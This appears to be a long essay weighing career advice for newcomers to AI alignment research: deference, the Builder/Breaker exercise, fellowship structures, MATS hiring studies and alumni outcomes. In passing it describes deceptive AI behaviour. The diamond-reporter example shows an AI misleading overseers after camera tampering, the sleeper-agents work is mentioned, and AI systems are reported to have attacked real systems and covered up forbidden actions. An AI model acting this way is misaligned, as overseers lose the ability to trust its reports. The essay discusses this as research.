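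Ines could test one of her beliefs, such as "advanced AIs will be built roughly like today's language models." If she can't say why she believes it, or what she'd expect to see if it were false, she has probably picked it up from the people around her, though it could still be right. TsviBT recommends that people say openly when they are deferring, and to whom, so that others can take the argument to that person. He also thinks that investigating a question properly takes so much work that nobody can do it for more than a few questions.

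TsviBT worries most about background questions, because a person's answers to them determine what that person investigates. Suppose Ines accepts from a mentor that the AIs that matter will resemble current ones, and spends four years building tools for inspecting current ones. She may get good results the whole time. She can learn from her experiments that one tool works better than another, but not that the resemblance won't hold, because all of them assume it will. By the end she has a job, a reputation and a set of skills that are worth much less if she was wrong. He therefore wants people to question their key assumptions early and often.

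*Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2022) explains why a borrowed conclusion is less useful than one a person has worked out, even when both are correct. If Ines knows only that her mentor thinks probes are promising, she doesn't know which result should worry her or which kind of probe to build next. She may also be wrong about what her mentor thinks, since the mentor might be working on probes because a funder likes them. And when many people copy the same few researchers, they all pick up the same mistakes, but to outsiders they seem to have reached their conclusions independently.

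TsviBT, who has mentored in several programs, saw many newcomers at workshops ask established researchers what was important and what they should work on. He thinks they were "downloading a consensus to defer to," and says he never figured out how to make them see it. He tells mentors to give motivated newcomers firm but very abstract advice, much as a climbing coach might suggest trying more varied moves without saying where to put a foot. Nanda's exercise of guessing a mentor's scores for project ideas trains almost the opposite habit.

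The argument about background assumptions seems right, but it applies to independent thinkers as well. Somebody who works alone for four years on her own wrong picture of minds has lost just as much time, and she has fewer colleagues who might notice the mistake. TsviBT's reading list adds to the danger, because all of it comes from one writer who has long argued that alignment is extremely hard. TsviBT tells readers to learn from such people while doubting their background conclusions, which a newcomer who has read nobody else may find difficult.

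### One round of Builder/Breaker

TsviBT's main exercise is a game called Builder/Breaker. A builder proposes a way to make an AI safe, and a breaker describes a situation in which the proposal would fail. One person can play both parts. The terms come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. TsviBT tells newcomers to break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two more and break those, along with some from the literature. He calls this one of his few most important pieces of advice and thinks people should do five or ten times as much of it as they otherwise would.

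*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) works through a short example.

1. The builder proposes an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions. It would be very useful, and because it doesn't act in the world it would have no reason to act against anyone.
2. The breaker asks what happens if a rival company builds an AI that does act, six months later. The rival's AI could still cause a catastrophe, and the proposal doesn't explain how an oracle would prevent it.
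3. The builder repairs the proposal. People will train the oracle to predict whether a research program would end in disaster, and which arguments would persuade the people running it to stop.

The example ends there, but a breaker could go on to object that people have to grade the oracle's answers to train it, and nobody knows the right answer to "would this program end in catastrophe?" They could train it on easier questions and hope it stays honest on the hard ones.

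Christiano and colleagues argue against a hope of this kind. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond, and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions about what is going on. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell from the camera whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that passes on what the AI knows would answer correctly in every training case. So would a reporter that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, because in those cases the person is right. But if the AI tampers with the camera undetected, the second reporter will say that the diamond is still there even if it is gone. Training on simple cases therefore gives no assurance about which reporter people will get.

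The oracle might likewise learn to give the answers its trainers would find convincing, and those answers now include advice on how to persuade people.

At first the oracle was supposed to be safe because it did nothing. After the repair, people had to rely on its answers, so safety depended on its being honest, and nobody had explained how to make it honest. TsviBT recommends starting with complete proposals because people who work only on components don't learn about "shell games". He doesn't define the phrase, but he seems to mean cases like this, where each fix moves the difficulty somewhere else. Someone who had worked only on the oracle's accuracy might never have noticed that the difficulty had moved.

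Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of agency, makes a similar case in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). The field has many established sub-problems, such as stopping an AI from gaming its reward, but no specific plan for combining their solutions. A newcomer who picks a sub-problem therefore can't be very confident that solving it will contribute to anything. Demski recommends working on the whole problem, "at least for a little while," before choosing one part. The newcomer should then have some idea of which plans her work might belong to. She may also find that the same vague words, such as "agent" or "values", repeatedly hinder her, which gives her a reason to work on those concepts.

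The game also answers Nanda's argument that research taste should wait because the feedback is slow. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* accepts that reality gives little feedback about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and offers the game as the best available substitute. A player can find a flaw in an afternoon. After enough rounds, she starts to recognize recurring flaws, which she can also look for in a mentor's agenda.

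This feedback is hard for a beginner to use because it consists of more argument. A probe's failure doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but somebody has to judge whether a breaker's objection is fatal, unlikely or confused, and beginners aren't good at that.

A commenter on Demski's post thought that the game could mislead experienced players too. If they treat each speculative danger as settled, they can explore only a tiny, contorted set of solutions and lose touch with the actual problem. In the commenter's example of rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds, a breaker will point out that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and the players may then discard the whole method. But which of the two the AI learns to care about probably depends on details of training that researchers could start to investigate now.

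Demski replied that the builder is free to answer that way, and can return to a proposal that looked unpromising. He suspected that players who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing the game badly. That is a fair defence of the rules, but it helps a newcomer less, since she will probably play badly while she is learning. She could guard against this by ending each round with a question that an experiment might answer. Ines, for example, could train a small model on easy questions and check whether it stays honest on slightly harder ones. The result wouldn't settle what an oracle would do, but it might show her that one of her objections was weaker than it sounded.

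### What TsviBT expects it to cost

TsviBT warns that newcomers who work on the problems he cares about can expect less funding, fewer positions, less mentorship, less political influence and fewer collaborators, because these problems tend to be hard to explain to outsiders. The problems are also much harder to work on. He suggests doing some easier-to-explain work alongside, and tells people to avoid unnecessary sacrifices and keep ways of retreating open. If they would have to give up too much, he thinks they should say so rather than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it deals with the hard parts.

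A commenter also pointed out that someone with a real gift for this work may have no way to show it, because many people wrongly believe they are good at big ideas. The obvious way to prove oneself is to work up through ordinary technical research, which may put off experienced people from other fields.

TsviBT agreed that this was a big problem and didn't know what to do about it. He has suggested to about ten people that they get some kind of job, spend five hours a week working on alignment from scratch, write about it, and do more if they make progress. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone. The possible exceptions are a few people, including himself, who ended up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Some of them had jobs unrelated to AI safety. He guesses that people who take safety-related jobs usually adopt their employer's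 opinions, but calls this speculation.

Five hours a week comes to about 130 hours over six months, which is less than Nanda's single month of preparation. That's very little time for the hardest problem TsviBT can think of, especially as he says he can keep up only about 0.7 of a serious inquiry at once. He also mentions the obvious alternative of paying newcomers for one to four years of completely fresh investigation. He thinks this would be the natural way to find out whether somebody can contribute, but expensive for everyone involved.

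He suggests that the waste might be limited, because most people who try this get nowhere, can more or less tell, and give up fairly quickly. But he also thinks the work may often take perseverance, and someone who is getting nowhere in month five can't easily tell whether to give up or keep going.

### Does anyone recommend a long survey?

None of these advisers tells newcomers to spend months comparing agendas, which suggests that they don't disagree over whether to start now or read everything first. Wentworth asks for a skim, TsviBT discourages wide reading, and Ngo wants every alignment researcher to know the ideas in an introductory course, but only eventually.

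Of the senior researchers, Demski comes closest to giving this advice. He asks newcomers to spend "a little while" proposing and breaking plans, not working through a reading list. *Leveling Up*, a collection of resources for junior researchers, quotes his hope that newcomers will help solve the problem, "not just follow directions or read what's already been written."

The clearest advice to survey existing agendas comes from a comment under Wentworth's post. The commenter told people considering independent research to skim several agendas, or an overview of them, and then read the abstracts and first pages of some of the papers. The reader should then decide which approach looks most likely to improve alignment and which one they could contribute to most. The commenter added that anyone who finds that the approaches all seem the same is probably not cut out to work independently. The survey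 would take only perhaps a week or two, and the commenter meant it more as a test of the reader's judgement than as a way to learn the field.

The usual contrast is too strong. The advisers disagree much more about what a newcomer should be able to explain before she joins an agenda. Nanda says she can start without a theory of how her project would make AI safer. Wentworth wants her to have one she can defend to strangers, at least by the time she asks for money. TsviBT wants her to know which parts of that theory she has borrowed.

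### Judging agendas as a beginner

One objection to this advice is that newcomers don't yet have the research taste they need to compare agendas. Some people who tried to form their own views struggled. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist describes asking two friends at a local career club in 2022 why people believed that anyone could build safe AI at all. One friend took the question as a prediction that AI would destroy humanity within decades. The data scientist didn't think that, but couldn't explain to anyone what they did think.

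In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Nanda recalls hearing as he entered the field that he needed to form his own beliefs instead of working on things because smarter people cared about them. This message caused him "paralysing uncertainty and anxiety" and almost made him give up. He thinks he interpreted it in an unhealthy way, but the harm still seems serious, because the field could easily have lost someone who went on to lead a research team.

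Both cases show that demanding a complete view can do harm, but not that newcomers should make no comparisons. A smaller demand might be manageable. Wentworth once compared notes with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, on how they would each judge grant applications. They have very different views of what matters most, so they expected to rank the applications differently. But they thought they would mostly agree on which ones deserved any funding, since that only takes a plausible story of how the work could prove valuable. They were speculating, and both are experts. Still, if they find it easier to identify plausible projects than to rank them, a beginner probably does too. Ines may be unable to say whether interpretability is better than scalable oversight, but still notice that one mentor can explain how a project would help while another can't.

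A newcomer who defers still needs judgement, because she has to choose whom to defer to when the experts disagree. TsviBT suggests that even if she can't assess the subject, she can decide in advance what would make her stop trusting someone. She might stop if a researcher made visible errors in the central argument, or had a record of plausible claims that others later showed to be wrong. She could start checking for these in her first month.

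The other common worry is that people will read instead of working. This clearly happens. The graduate who wrote to Nanda found that each new article undid the last plan. But Wentworth tells readers to publish a strategy, and TsviBT tells them to stop reading almost at once, so someone who only read for a year would be following neither.

A stronger worry is that newcomers could spend the year thinking without producing anything useful. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says that some people stay too abstract and never turn their ideas into anything definite enough to use, while others settle on a convenient definition too early. A newcomer may not know which mistake she is prone to. Byrnes's habit of studying a topic in order to give a talk on it helps, because she would soon find out whether she has anything to say. TsviBT's route has no such check, so his reader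 could spend six months getting better at breaking proposals and still have nothing that anyone else could use.

### The first six months under four advisers

Only Nanda gives a timetable, in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). The other rows combine advice that Ngo, Wentworth and TsviBT give without a timetable. "Inferred" marks anything an adviser's recommendations imply but he doesn't state. Most of the last column is inferred because none of the four says when a newcomer would discover she had picked the wrong agenda.

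| Adviser | What she reads | What she makes | When a wrong choice would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Many papers skimmed and at least one read closely, alongside coding, in the first month | A simple transformer, then projects of one to five days, then sprints of one to two weeks with write-ups | Bad project: within hours or at the next sprint review. Bad agenda: no set point (inferred) |
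| Ngo | Whatever the project requires (inferred); the ideas in an alignment course "eventually" | Working algorithms and repeated experiments, then extensions of them, ideally under a mentor | Poor fit: within weeks or months, from fast feedback (inferred). Bad agenda: possibly years (inferred) |
| Wentworth | A skim of several agendas, a closer reading of those nearest her own direction, and accounts of failed strategies | Answers to the Hamming questions, public posts on her strategy, and a grant application | Weak strategy: after about three to six months, from comments or a grant decision (inferred). Wrong picture of the problem: possibly years (inferred) |
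| TsviBT | A few core texts, mostly by Yudkowsky, and later some proposals to break | About five complete proposals with the reasons they fail, then more; a list of beliefs she has borrowed (inferred) | Bad proposal: within days or weeks (inferred). Bad background assumption: when she questions it, which can take years |

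## What training programs and employers ask of newcomers

Whichever advice newcomers follow, they usually need a paid position, and most of these are tied to a particular research agenda. Training programs offer a few months with particular mentors on particular projects, and employers mostly hire people for work they have already planned. MATS has twice asked organisations in the field what kind of people they want, and both times they wanted people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. The second time, most of the technical organisations also expected people who can create agendas to become more valuable within two years.

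### How a fellowship comes with an agenda

Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a fellowship in which newcomers work full-time with a mentor from an organisation such as Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Pivotal pays fellows £6,000 to £8,000, with £2,000 for travel and accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. Most write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. About 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months.

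At MATS, a fellow joins a stream led by one or more mentors. Each stream in the winter 2026 round had its own agenda, methods and mentoring focus, according to MATS's *Stream overview*. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, puts participants into teams to work on projects selected in advance.

SPAR, which also matches newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 in its *Research Projects*. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to find the patterns inside a model that accompany deception and power-seeking, and to use them to stop the model before it acts. Anyone who joins is betting that such patterns exist and that researchers can detect them in time. Participants can doubt both assumptions while working on the project, but they can't easily switch to other work.

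Programs have good reasons to work like this. A mentor can spot a mistake in her own area within minutes but might need days to judge an idea from outside it. Also, in a nine-week program, a fellow who spent two weeks comparing agendas would use up more than a fifth of her time before starting her paper.

As a result, Ines, the physics graduate, chooses an agenda when she fills in the application form. If she picks a mentor from a short description and then takes the longest extension, she'll spend about eight months on that mentor's agenda. This is less worrying if she follows Ngo's advice to look for the best mentor, because she can take the research skills elsewhere. But if she wants to compare agendas first, she has to do it before she applies.

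### Which agendas have places

Some research agendas have many more fellowship places than others. Pranjal Garg studied this in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), after several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety. To find out where the field is betting on training its next researchers, Garg labelled the projects and mentor streams on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp with their research themes. Garg thinks fellowship projects are "more like a bet than a menu".

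Only people with the time and standing to mentor can offer a project, so the number of projects listed on a theme mostly depends on how many such people work on it. This affects how a newcomer should read the lists. The Shallow Review estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. If half the researchers on each agenda took two newcomers, natural abstractions would have at most ten places and pragmatic interpretability would have 30 to 60, even if natural abstractions were the more promising agenda.

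A newcomer who applies everywhere and accepts the first offer will probably end up working on one of the larger agendas without having decided that it was the most promising. Some of these newcomers later become mentors, which makes the large agendas even larger.

Counts by theme also need care because one project can belong to several themes. For example, SPAR tags Song and Sun's project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Not all the work on offer is experimental. MATS labels some of its winter 2026 streams as theory, and others as strategy and forecasting, policy, security or biosecurity.

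### Three types of researcher, and who wanted them in 2024

For MATS's first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews took place in the winter and spring of 2024 and lasted 30 to 120 minutes each. They were anonymous, and the study summarises them together, so readers can't tell how many of the 31 people held a given opinion.

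The study sorts researchers into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly within an established agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment.
- Connectors create new agendas by linking theory and experiment. Most of them can run experiments too, but they choose which ones to run from their own theories.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for making other people more productive, for example by managing them.

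Few people fit one type exactly, and experienced researchers often fit none. MATS's study gives Perez as its main example of an iterator and Nanda as another, and both tell newcomers to get on with experiments. Its connectors include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Perez and Nanda's advice may be excellent for future iterators and still not suit a future connector.

Employers mostly wanted iterators:

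| Kind of organisation | Whom it wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the big AI companies | Iterators, then amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder has already supplied the agenda |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators | A growing need for managers |
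| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then connectors | A preference for proposals on a few existing directions |
| Universities | Iterators, though they rated connectors higher than the companies and small organisations did | An interest in linking today's models to older ideas about AI |

Funders said they wanted more proposals on existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. From this, yams and colleagues inferred in their MATS study that funders would rather support people who think like iterators. Wentworth's 2021 post had told readers to work out their own strategy and then apply for a grant, but three years later funders had plenty of talented applicants and were less keen on new strategies. In the same study, yams and colleagues warned that there were few openings for theoretical work not tied to current AI methods, which is roughly the work TsviBT wants people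 to do.

Few organisations showed much interest in connectors, though most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a good record. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people don't have very good ones.

A commenter objected that MATS had asked only existing organisations, and wrote that asking them how many connectors they need is "a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want". An organisation built around one person's agenda has no vacancy for somebody with a different agenda, even if the field badly needs that agenda. yams replied that MATS had deliberately said little in the study about the people needed to found new organisations.

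Another commenter suspected that extra iterators would achieve less and less once a hundred people were working on the same agenda. According to yams, many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. yams thought most agendas could take more than a hundred iterators if they had enough managers and money, but told readers to treat this as advice for the next few months at least, not as a claim that the field would never need more connectors.

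The table is therefore good evidence about who could get hired in 2024, but weaker evidence about which researchers would do most for alignment, because employers know their own backlogs much better than they know whether the whole field is missing something.

### Why connectors take longer to train

MATS can turn someone with proven technical ability into an arguably useful iterator fairly quickly by giving them a problem and a supportive community, though people hired from other fields may still need six months or more of study. New iterators contribute experiments while learning to choose better ones. This is close to Nanda's timetable, in which people learn the quicker skills first and taste later.

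A connector has to absorb several conflicting theories of how advanced AI will behave before she can improve on any of them. Interviewees repeatedly told MATS that study and experiments alone aren't enough for this. The connectors they knew had read widely and regularly argued with a large group of people who could find the weak points in their ideas. Those people are busy and hard to reach. The connector also produces little in the meantime, so her funders have to pay for a long time before finding out whether it was worth it.

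Programs find it hard to spot future connectors, too. MATS can compare two applicants' papers and programming tests to find the faster iterator, but most interviewees thought that several experts would have to talk with an applicant over weeks to recognize a promising connector.

This partly supports the advice to form one's own view, but it conflicts with TsviBT's version, which discourages wide reading. The interviewees thought good connectors had read widely. They also thought connectors were more likely than iterators to get stuck on an early idea, and that arguing with other people corrected this. Builder/Breaker gives a newcomer some of that argument, though she would probably get more from it if her opponent had read different things.

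A newcomer may also be able to become a connector more slowly, by starting with experiments and setting her own agenda years later. MATS decided to favour iterators in its selection partly because it believes that, with enough experience, they often do well in connector roles. It gives no figures for how many people manage this, and it accepts that some iterators will never lead a team.

MATS wanted to be more like a residency than a bootcamp for people who start as connectors. It thought that judging them by a few weeks' output would hold back their development.

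### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025. The report is presented as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it covers fewer people in governance than in technical work. Its references to "a majority" of technical organisations are therefore not precise shares.

Employers still strongly preferred iterators. They were mainly short of senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so some organisations couldn't take on juniors even when they had the money. They hired people who could already work with very little supervision. That is reasonable for each employer, but it leaves fewer places where junior researchers can learn to work that way.

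Employers give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. A mentor who will vouch for Ines is therefore valuable to her even if the project fails. This gives her a good career reason to join an apprenticeship whether or not the mentor's agenda is right, since she would get no such reference from spending the same months at home looking for flaws in proposals.

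But employers want people who can both follow instructions well and work independently. Some said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does good work only under close supervision. They suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste and independence as well as speed. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them look at four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research.

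In contrast to the findings about current vacancies, most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent trend. MATS Research also thinks that training people who set agendas may be worth more to the field as a whole than training people to work on existing ones.

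A reader who asked how well the 2024 study had held up was told that nobody had formally checked. According to the reply, the three types still seemed useful, but companies increasingly wanted people who were part connector and part iterator, or at least iterators with exceptional taste.

Timing makes this difficult for a newcomer. If Ines starts a nine-week fellowship in January 2027 and takes a six-month extension, she'll be looking for a job in September 2027, about three months before the employers' two-year forecast ends. She'd be applying for the jobs of 2027 with training meant for those of 2025. She can't simply train as a connector instead, because that takes longer than eight months and she'd have less to show for it.

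The obvious compromise is to learn to run experiments while also learning how the agendas compare. The 2025 study includes a similar recommendation, that researchers get broad exposure to forecasting, the economics of computing power, and the questions of which threats are plausible, which agendas address them and what each agenda assumes. This is the clearest support for surveying the agendas from anyone who trains newcomers, although the advice is for people who run programs and doesn't specify how many hours to spend.

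MATS had already found it hard to broaden fellows' training. Fellows in its third round, when seminars were compulsory, rated them lower than fellows in the next two rounds, when they were optional. The same happened when MATS required readings and discussion groups from an introductory course. Attendance at the optional sessions fell as fellows gave more time to their projects. MATS concluded that fellows know best what they need.

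The ratings don't quite show whether the seminars helped fellows make better decisions, because a fellow with a paper due in three weeks will resent a seminar on someone else's agenda even if it would improve her next decision. MATS would have had to ask fellows a year later to find out.

### Refine, which asked for new agendas

In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture tried the opposite approach. Its researcher Adam Shimi thought the field had far too few conceptual approaches to alignment, and that the available mentoring steered people towards the existing ones. Conjecture used money from the Long-Term Future Fund to run a program called Refine from August to October. Participants were supposed to develop their own ideas, with some teaching and a lot of feedback, rather than join a mentor's project.

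Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) is Shimi's retrospective on a program that aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, as Wentworth, Christiano and Byrnes have. Five people took part, and Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants ended up pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected way of helping the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

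The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. All five said they would highly recommend the program, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Shimi noted that some participants had worked on alignment before, and that other researchers gave negative feedback.

Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. Refine had advertised on forums and chat groups where people already shared many ideas, so it wasn't going to attract linguists or sociologists. It also hadn't selected hard enough for people who could generate ideas, change their minds and cope with working alone.

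The other explanation was the teaching. Shimi wished the program had begun with exercises on how a piece of research would lead to safe AI, an effort to find holes in people's models of the problem, and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". So the person who had tried hardest to produce original agendas came to think that participants needed to see the existing ones first. This is closer to Wentworth's advice to skim the field than to TsviBT's advice to read little.

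Refine ended after one round for several reasons. Hitting the target would have taken more work. MATS and other programs were starting to support conceptual research, which they had hardly done when Shimi planned Refine. Shimi also thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected than training people. He had begun to doubt the target too, because creating new researchers leaves them the hard question of how to solve alignment.

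This result is only weak evidence that newcomers can't create agendas, because Shimi judged just five people, a few weeks after a three-month program. If MATS is right that connectors develop slowly, we should expect a zero that early even from a program that works. The result does count against the hope that a newcomer can go from being interested in the field to doing original work in a single summer.

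One commenter who took part in MATS's 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds, which moved towards apprenticeship. Programs based on a bet like Shimi's still exist. AFFINE has since held an intensive retreat where participants mostly teach each other and look for new ways to frame the deepest difficulties of alignment. They can talk to mentors about how to do research, but they don't come to work on a mentor's project.

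### What happened to the alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed former fellows from its first four rounds and got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and only one person was working on making AI more capable.

The missing replies could change the result a lot. If the 72 people who replied are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total, and 56 of them were known to be in alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were in alignment, and 90% if all of them were. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey results aren't enough to narrow it down.

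For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships rather than rely on surveys. About 80% of them seemed to still be working in AI safety. Clay calls the figure directional because he worked quickly with AI tools and used his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. He estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter also pointed out that people who have left the field are less likely to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile.

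Clay also found that about 11% of the alumni did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20% among alumni of ERA, a research fellowship, and 7% among alumni of MATS. Clay thought this was a bit inefficient, while a commenter compared it to students trying several internships before graduating. Either view could be right, because the data doesn't show whether people changed agendas or just needed another few months of funding.

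None of these figures measures what the fellowship itself achieved. MATS looks for fellows who are already "90 percent of the way there", and yams and colleagues acknowledge that selection accounts for much of the results. Many of those fellows would have entered the field anyway. According to MATS, 24% of fellows in the winter 2023–24 round might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% might have done it with one. Fellows could choose more than one answer.

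MATS reported that 78% of alumni who responded to a survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit, counts MATS among the most transparent programs but objects to combining the two answers, because "possibly" is a weak claim. It also notes that MATS had no comparison group. *Where do MATS alumni go* analyzes a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. It cautions that participation was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond.

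An estimate of MATS's effect, however accurate, wouldn't settle the dispute between the advisers, because it would compare doing a fellowship with not doing one. A newcomer wants to know whether fellows who compared agendas first did better than similar fellows who didn't. "Still works in AI safety" is also a poor measure of how well fellows did, because it counts someone who spends ten years on a hopeless agenda as a success and someone who sees that it's hopeless and leaves the field as a failure.

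A program could run a better test by randomly choosing 60 of 120 fellows to get two extra weeks to compare agendas before they pick a mentor. Three years later, researchers who didn't know which group each fellow had been in could judge the work. The result might still be unclear, because if the extra weeks made no difference and every fellow had about an 80% chance of doing well, chance alone would produce a gap of seven percentage points or more between the groups about a third of the time. A modest benefit would be very hard to detect without several rounds of fellows.

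### Leading research and helping with it

There is little data on outcomes, so it helps to consider what job the newcomer wants. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers, distinguishes two kinds of role. Research leads set agendas and usually have a PhD, though Shah knew of several who didn't. Research helpers carry out projects that leads propose and need less research experience.

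*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide that draws heavily on Shah's page, lists the skills that leads and helpers need. A lead needs strong research taste and strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, but only moderate programming skill. A helper in experimental work ("contributor" in the guide) needs strong programming skill, but only moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment.

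Much of the conflicting advice fits this division. Someone who wants to help on an experimental team should learn to run experiments soon and can let the lead do most of the comparing of agendas, so Nanda's timetable suits her well. Someone who wants to lead a team has much more reason to work out what each agenda assumes before hiring anyone, because a bad choice would waste other people's years as well as her own.

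Helpers still have to choose whom to help, so they can't ignore agendas. Shah's page also dates from 2021, when a helper who wrote good code and left the direction to someone else had a clear place on a team. By late 2025, companies were telling MATS Research that even their iterators would need exceptional taste. A newcomer who plans to be a helper now will probably need some of a lead's judgement sooner than Shah's readers did.

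A newcomer may not know yet which role they want, and a fellowship that lets them make some of the decisions can help them find out. In one MATS stream, the mentor might assign a question on the first day, while in another the fellow might have to propose three and defend one. MATS's stream pages explain how each stream selects its projects, so newcomers can check this before they apply.

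## How mature each adviser takes the field to be

In a comment under his interview about choosing projects, Perez explains that he likes quick execution partly because he thinks some existing agendas are at least somewhat promising and too few people work on them. A researcher who works fast and well could then, for example, double the amount of good work on one agenda. But for people who don't find the existing agendas promising, or who think those agendas already get more work than they deserve, he writes that "this is the wrong approach".

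So quick execution needs an agenda that is both sound and short of people, and a newcomer can doubt either. The Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers already work on reverse-engineering neural networks, so even somebody who believes in that agenda completely will have trouble doubling anything. One more person on natural abstractions, a far smaller agenda, could make a big difference, but only if the agenda is any good, and people disagree about that. (A crowd doesn't prove that an agenda is full, since with enough managers and money it may still have work for more people.)

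### Working forward from an experiment or back from the goal

Perez calls his fast style forward-chaining. The researcher starts with an experiment she can run now and uses each result to choose the next. In back-chaining, she starts with the final goal, works out what reaching it would require, then what that would require, and so on until she gets to something she can do.

Ines, the physics graduate, has a probe that separates true statements from false ones in a small model. Working forward, she might try it on a larger model, then on statements in another language, then on longer texts. After a few months she may have a useful method, or a series of results that don't lead to one.

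Working backward, she would start from the goal that people can trust the answers of a model far more capable than they are. To do that, they would need a detector for when it was hiding something, and the detector would have to have been tested on models that really do hide things. She can train a small model to keep a secret and try her probe on it. She uses the same probe, but now she knows which failure would matter and why.

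Perez does both back-chaining and forward-chaining work, and gives the sleeper agents paper as an example of back-chaining. Researchers worried about a future AI that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. They didn't have one to study, so they built a stand-in. Perez thinks most researchers on the Alignment Forum would endorse back-chaining, while forward-chaining is controversial there, though less so among people who work on language models.

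He guesses that part of the disagreement is about whether alignment mainly lacks ideas or people to carry them out. If ideas are the main shortage, adding experimenters to a mistaken agenda will only produce more results that don't matter. But another clever agenda would help little if the field already has many that nobody has tried properly for lack of people. The employers who told MATS in 2024 about their long backlogs of experiments were short of people, at least for their own plans.

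The field's maturity affects how much back-chaining a newcomer has to do herself. A chemistry student can safely start with whatever experiment is next, because earlier chemists worked out which kinds of experiment lead to useful results. A newcomer to alignment can likewise rely on other people's back-chaining if somebody has done it well. Otherwise, she has to do some of it herself or rely on luck. Doing it herself is also risky, because a mistake about the goal, or about what future AI will be like, spoils every step that follows from it.

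### Optics before Newton, and the moon from ancient Greece

Wentworth doesn't think alignment research offers much to borrow. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* quotes Kuhn's description of optics before Newton, which had "no standard set of methods" and no agreed list of phenomena to explain, so each writer could choose his experiments fairly freely. Wentworth is pretty sure that alignment's current ways of framing its problems aren't enough, and concludes that the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of its senior researchers and organisations.

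The comparison supports his advice less than it seems to. Kuhn also thought the rival schools of optics had produced many of the concepts, observations and techniques that Newton later used. A student who joined a school with the wrong theory of light could still have made a measurement that Newton needed. Setting one's own direction makes most sense for someone with a reasonable chance of founding a better school, and most newcomers can't tell whether they have that chance.

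One of Wentworth's reasons has also weakened. In 2021 he wrote that alignment was largely a problem that hadn't happened yet, in a technology nobody had invented yet. In December 2026 Lindsey said one reason for changing the Anthropic team's work was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Researchers now have some real failures to study, but they still don't have an AI far more capable than people, so Wentworth's point holds for the systems he worries about most.

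TsviBT is more pessimistic. Under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a commenter asked what proper alignment research would be if most current work doesn't count. TsviBT answered with what he called a tacky analogy, in which people with the technology of ancient Greece are trying to reach the moon:

- Most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye.
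- Some interpretability is like finding better ways to grind stone. That might eventually lead to telescopes, which still wouldn't get anyone to the moon, and much later to other lenses that would help a bit.
- Experiments with "cheese vectors", in which researchers made a maze-solving network ignore the cheese by subtracting a pattern from its activity, are like mixing random substances. It won't work, but somebody might find substances that react, then explosives, and in the end rocket fuel.
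- Most agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agency, is like "mathematicians screwing around". It leads towards calculus, which a moon mission will need, but takes a very long time.

TsviBT adds that there must be some other approach that would solve alignment within 50 years, but he doesn't know what it is and, as far as he knows, neither does anyone else.

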